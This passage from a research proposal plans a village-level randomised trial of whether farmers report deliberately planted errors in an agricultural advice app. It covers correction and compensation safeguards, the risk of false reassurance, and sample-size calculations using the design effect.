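- Staff phone anyone who has not opened the correction, and ask whether the farmer passed the error on to neighbours.
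- The service replaces the false text in the chat history and keeps it out of future training data.
- An independent safety board can stop the trial, and a fund compensates any farmer who loses money by acting on a test error.

The corrections could do harm by making farmers feel protected. In the phishing study, employees who clicked on a fake email and then saw an optional training page became more likely to fall for later ones. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. The corrections should therefore include a plain statement that the app also makes mistakes that nobody has planted or caught. Thanking people for correct reports might also help, since Lain and colleagues found that employees who got such feedback reported more.

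The number of villages depends on how alike farmers in one village are. If 5% of farmers report the planted error without an intermediary and 10% with one, a trial that assigned individuals would need 432 farmers in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Assigning villages multiplies this by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of farmers per village and ρ is the share of the variation in reporting that lies between villages. The table assumes 20 farmers per village.

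| ρ | Design effect | Villages per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 43 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 104 |

The higher values are plausible because one energetic or idle intermediary affects everyone in her village. Recruiting more farmers in each village helps only a little. If ρ is 0.20, the trial needs at least 87 villages per arm, however many farmers take part in each. A small pilot could estimate ρ first. The researchers would also need extra villages to allow for farmers who drop out, and should count villages with inactive intermediaries as treated, since a real programme would have them too.

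Comparing the intermediary with phone calls would take a much bigger trial. If calls raised reporting to 7% and an intermediary raised it to 10%, each of those two arms would need about 132 villages, even with ρ at 0.05. If a programme could afford only 43 villages per arm, its trial could show whether an intermediary is better than a report button, but probably not whether she is better than a call centre.
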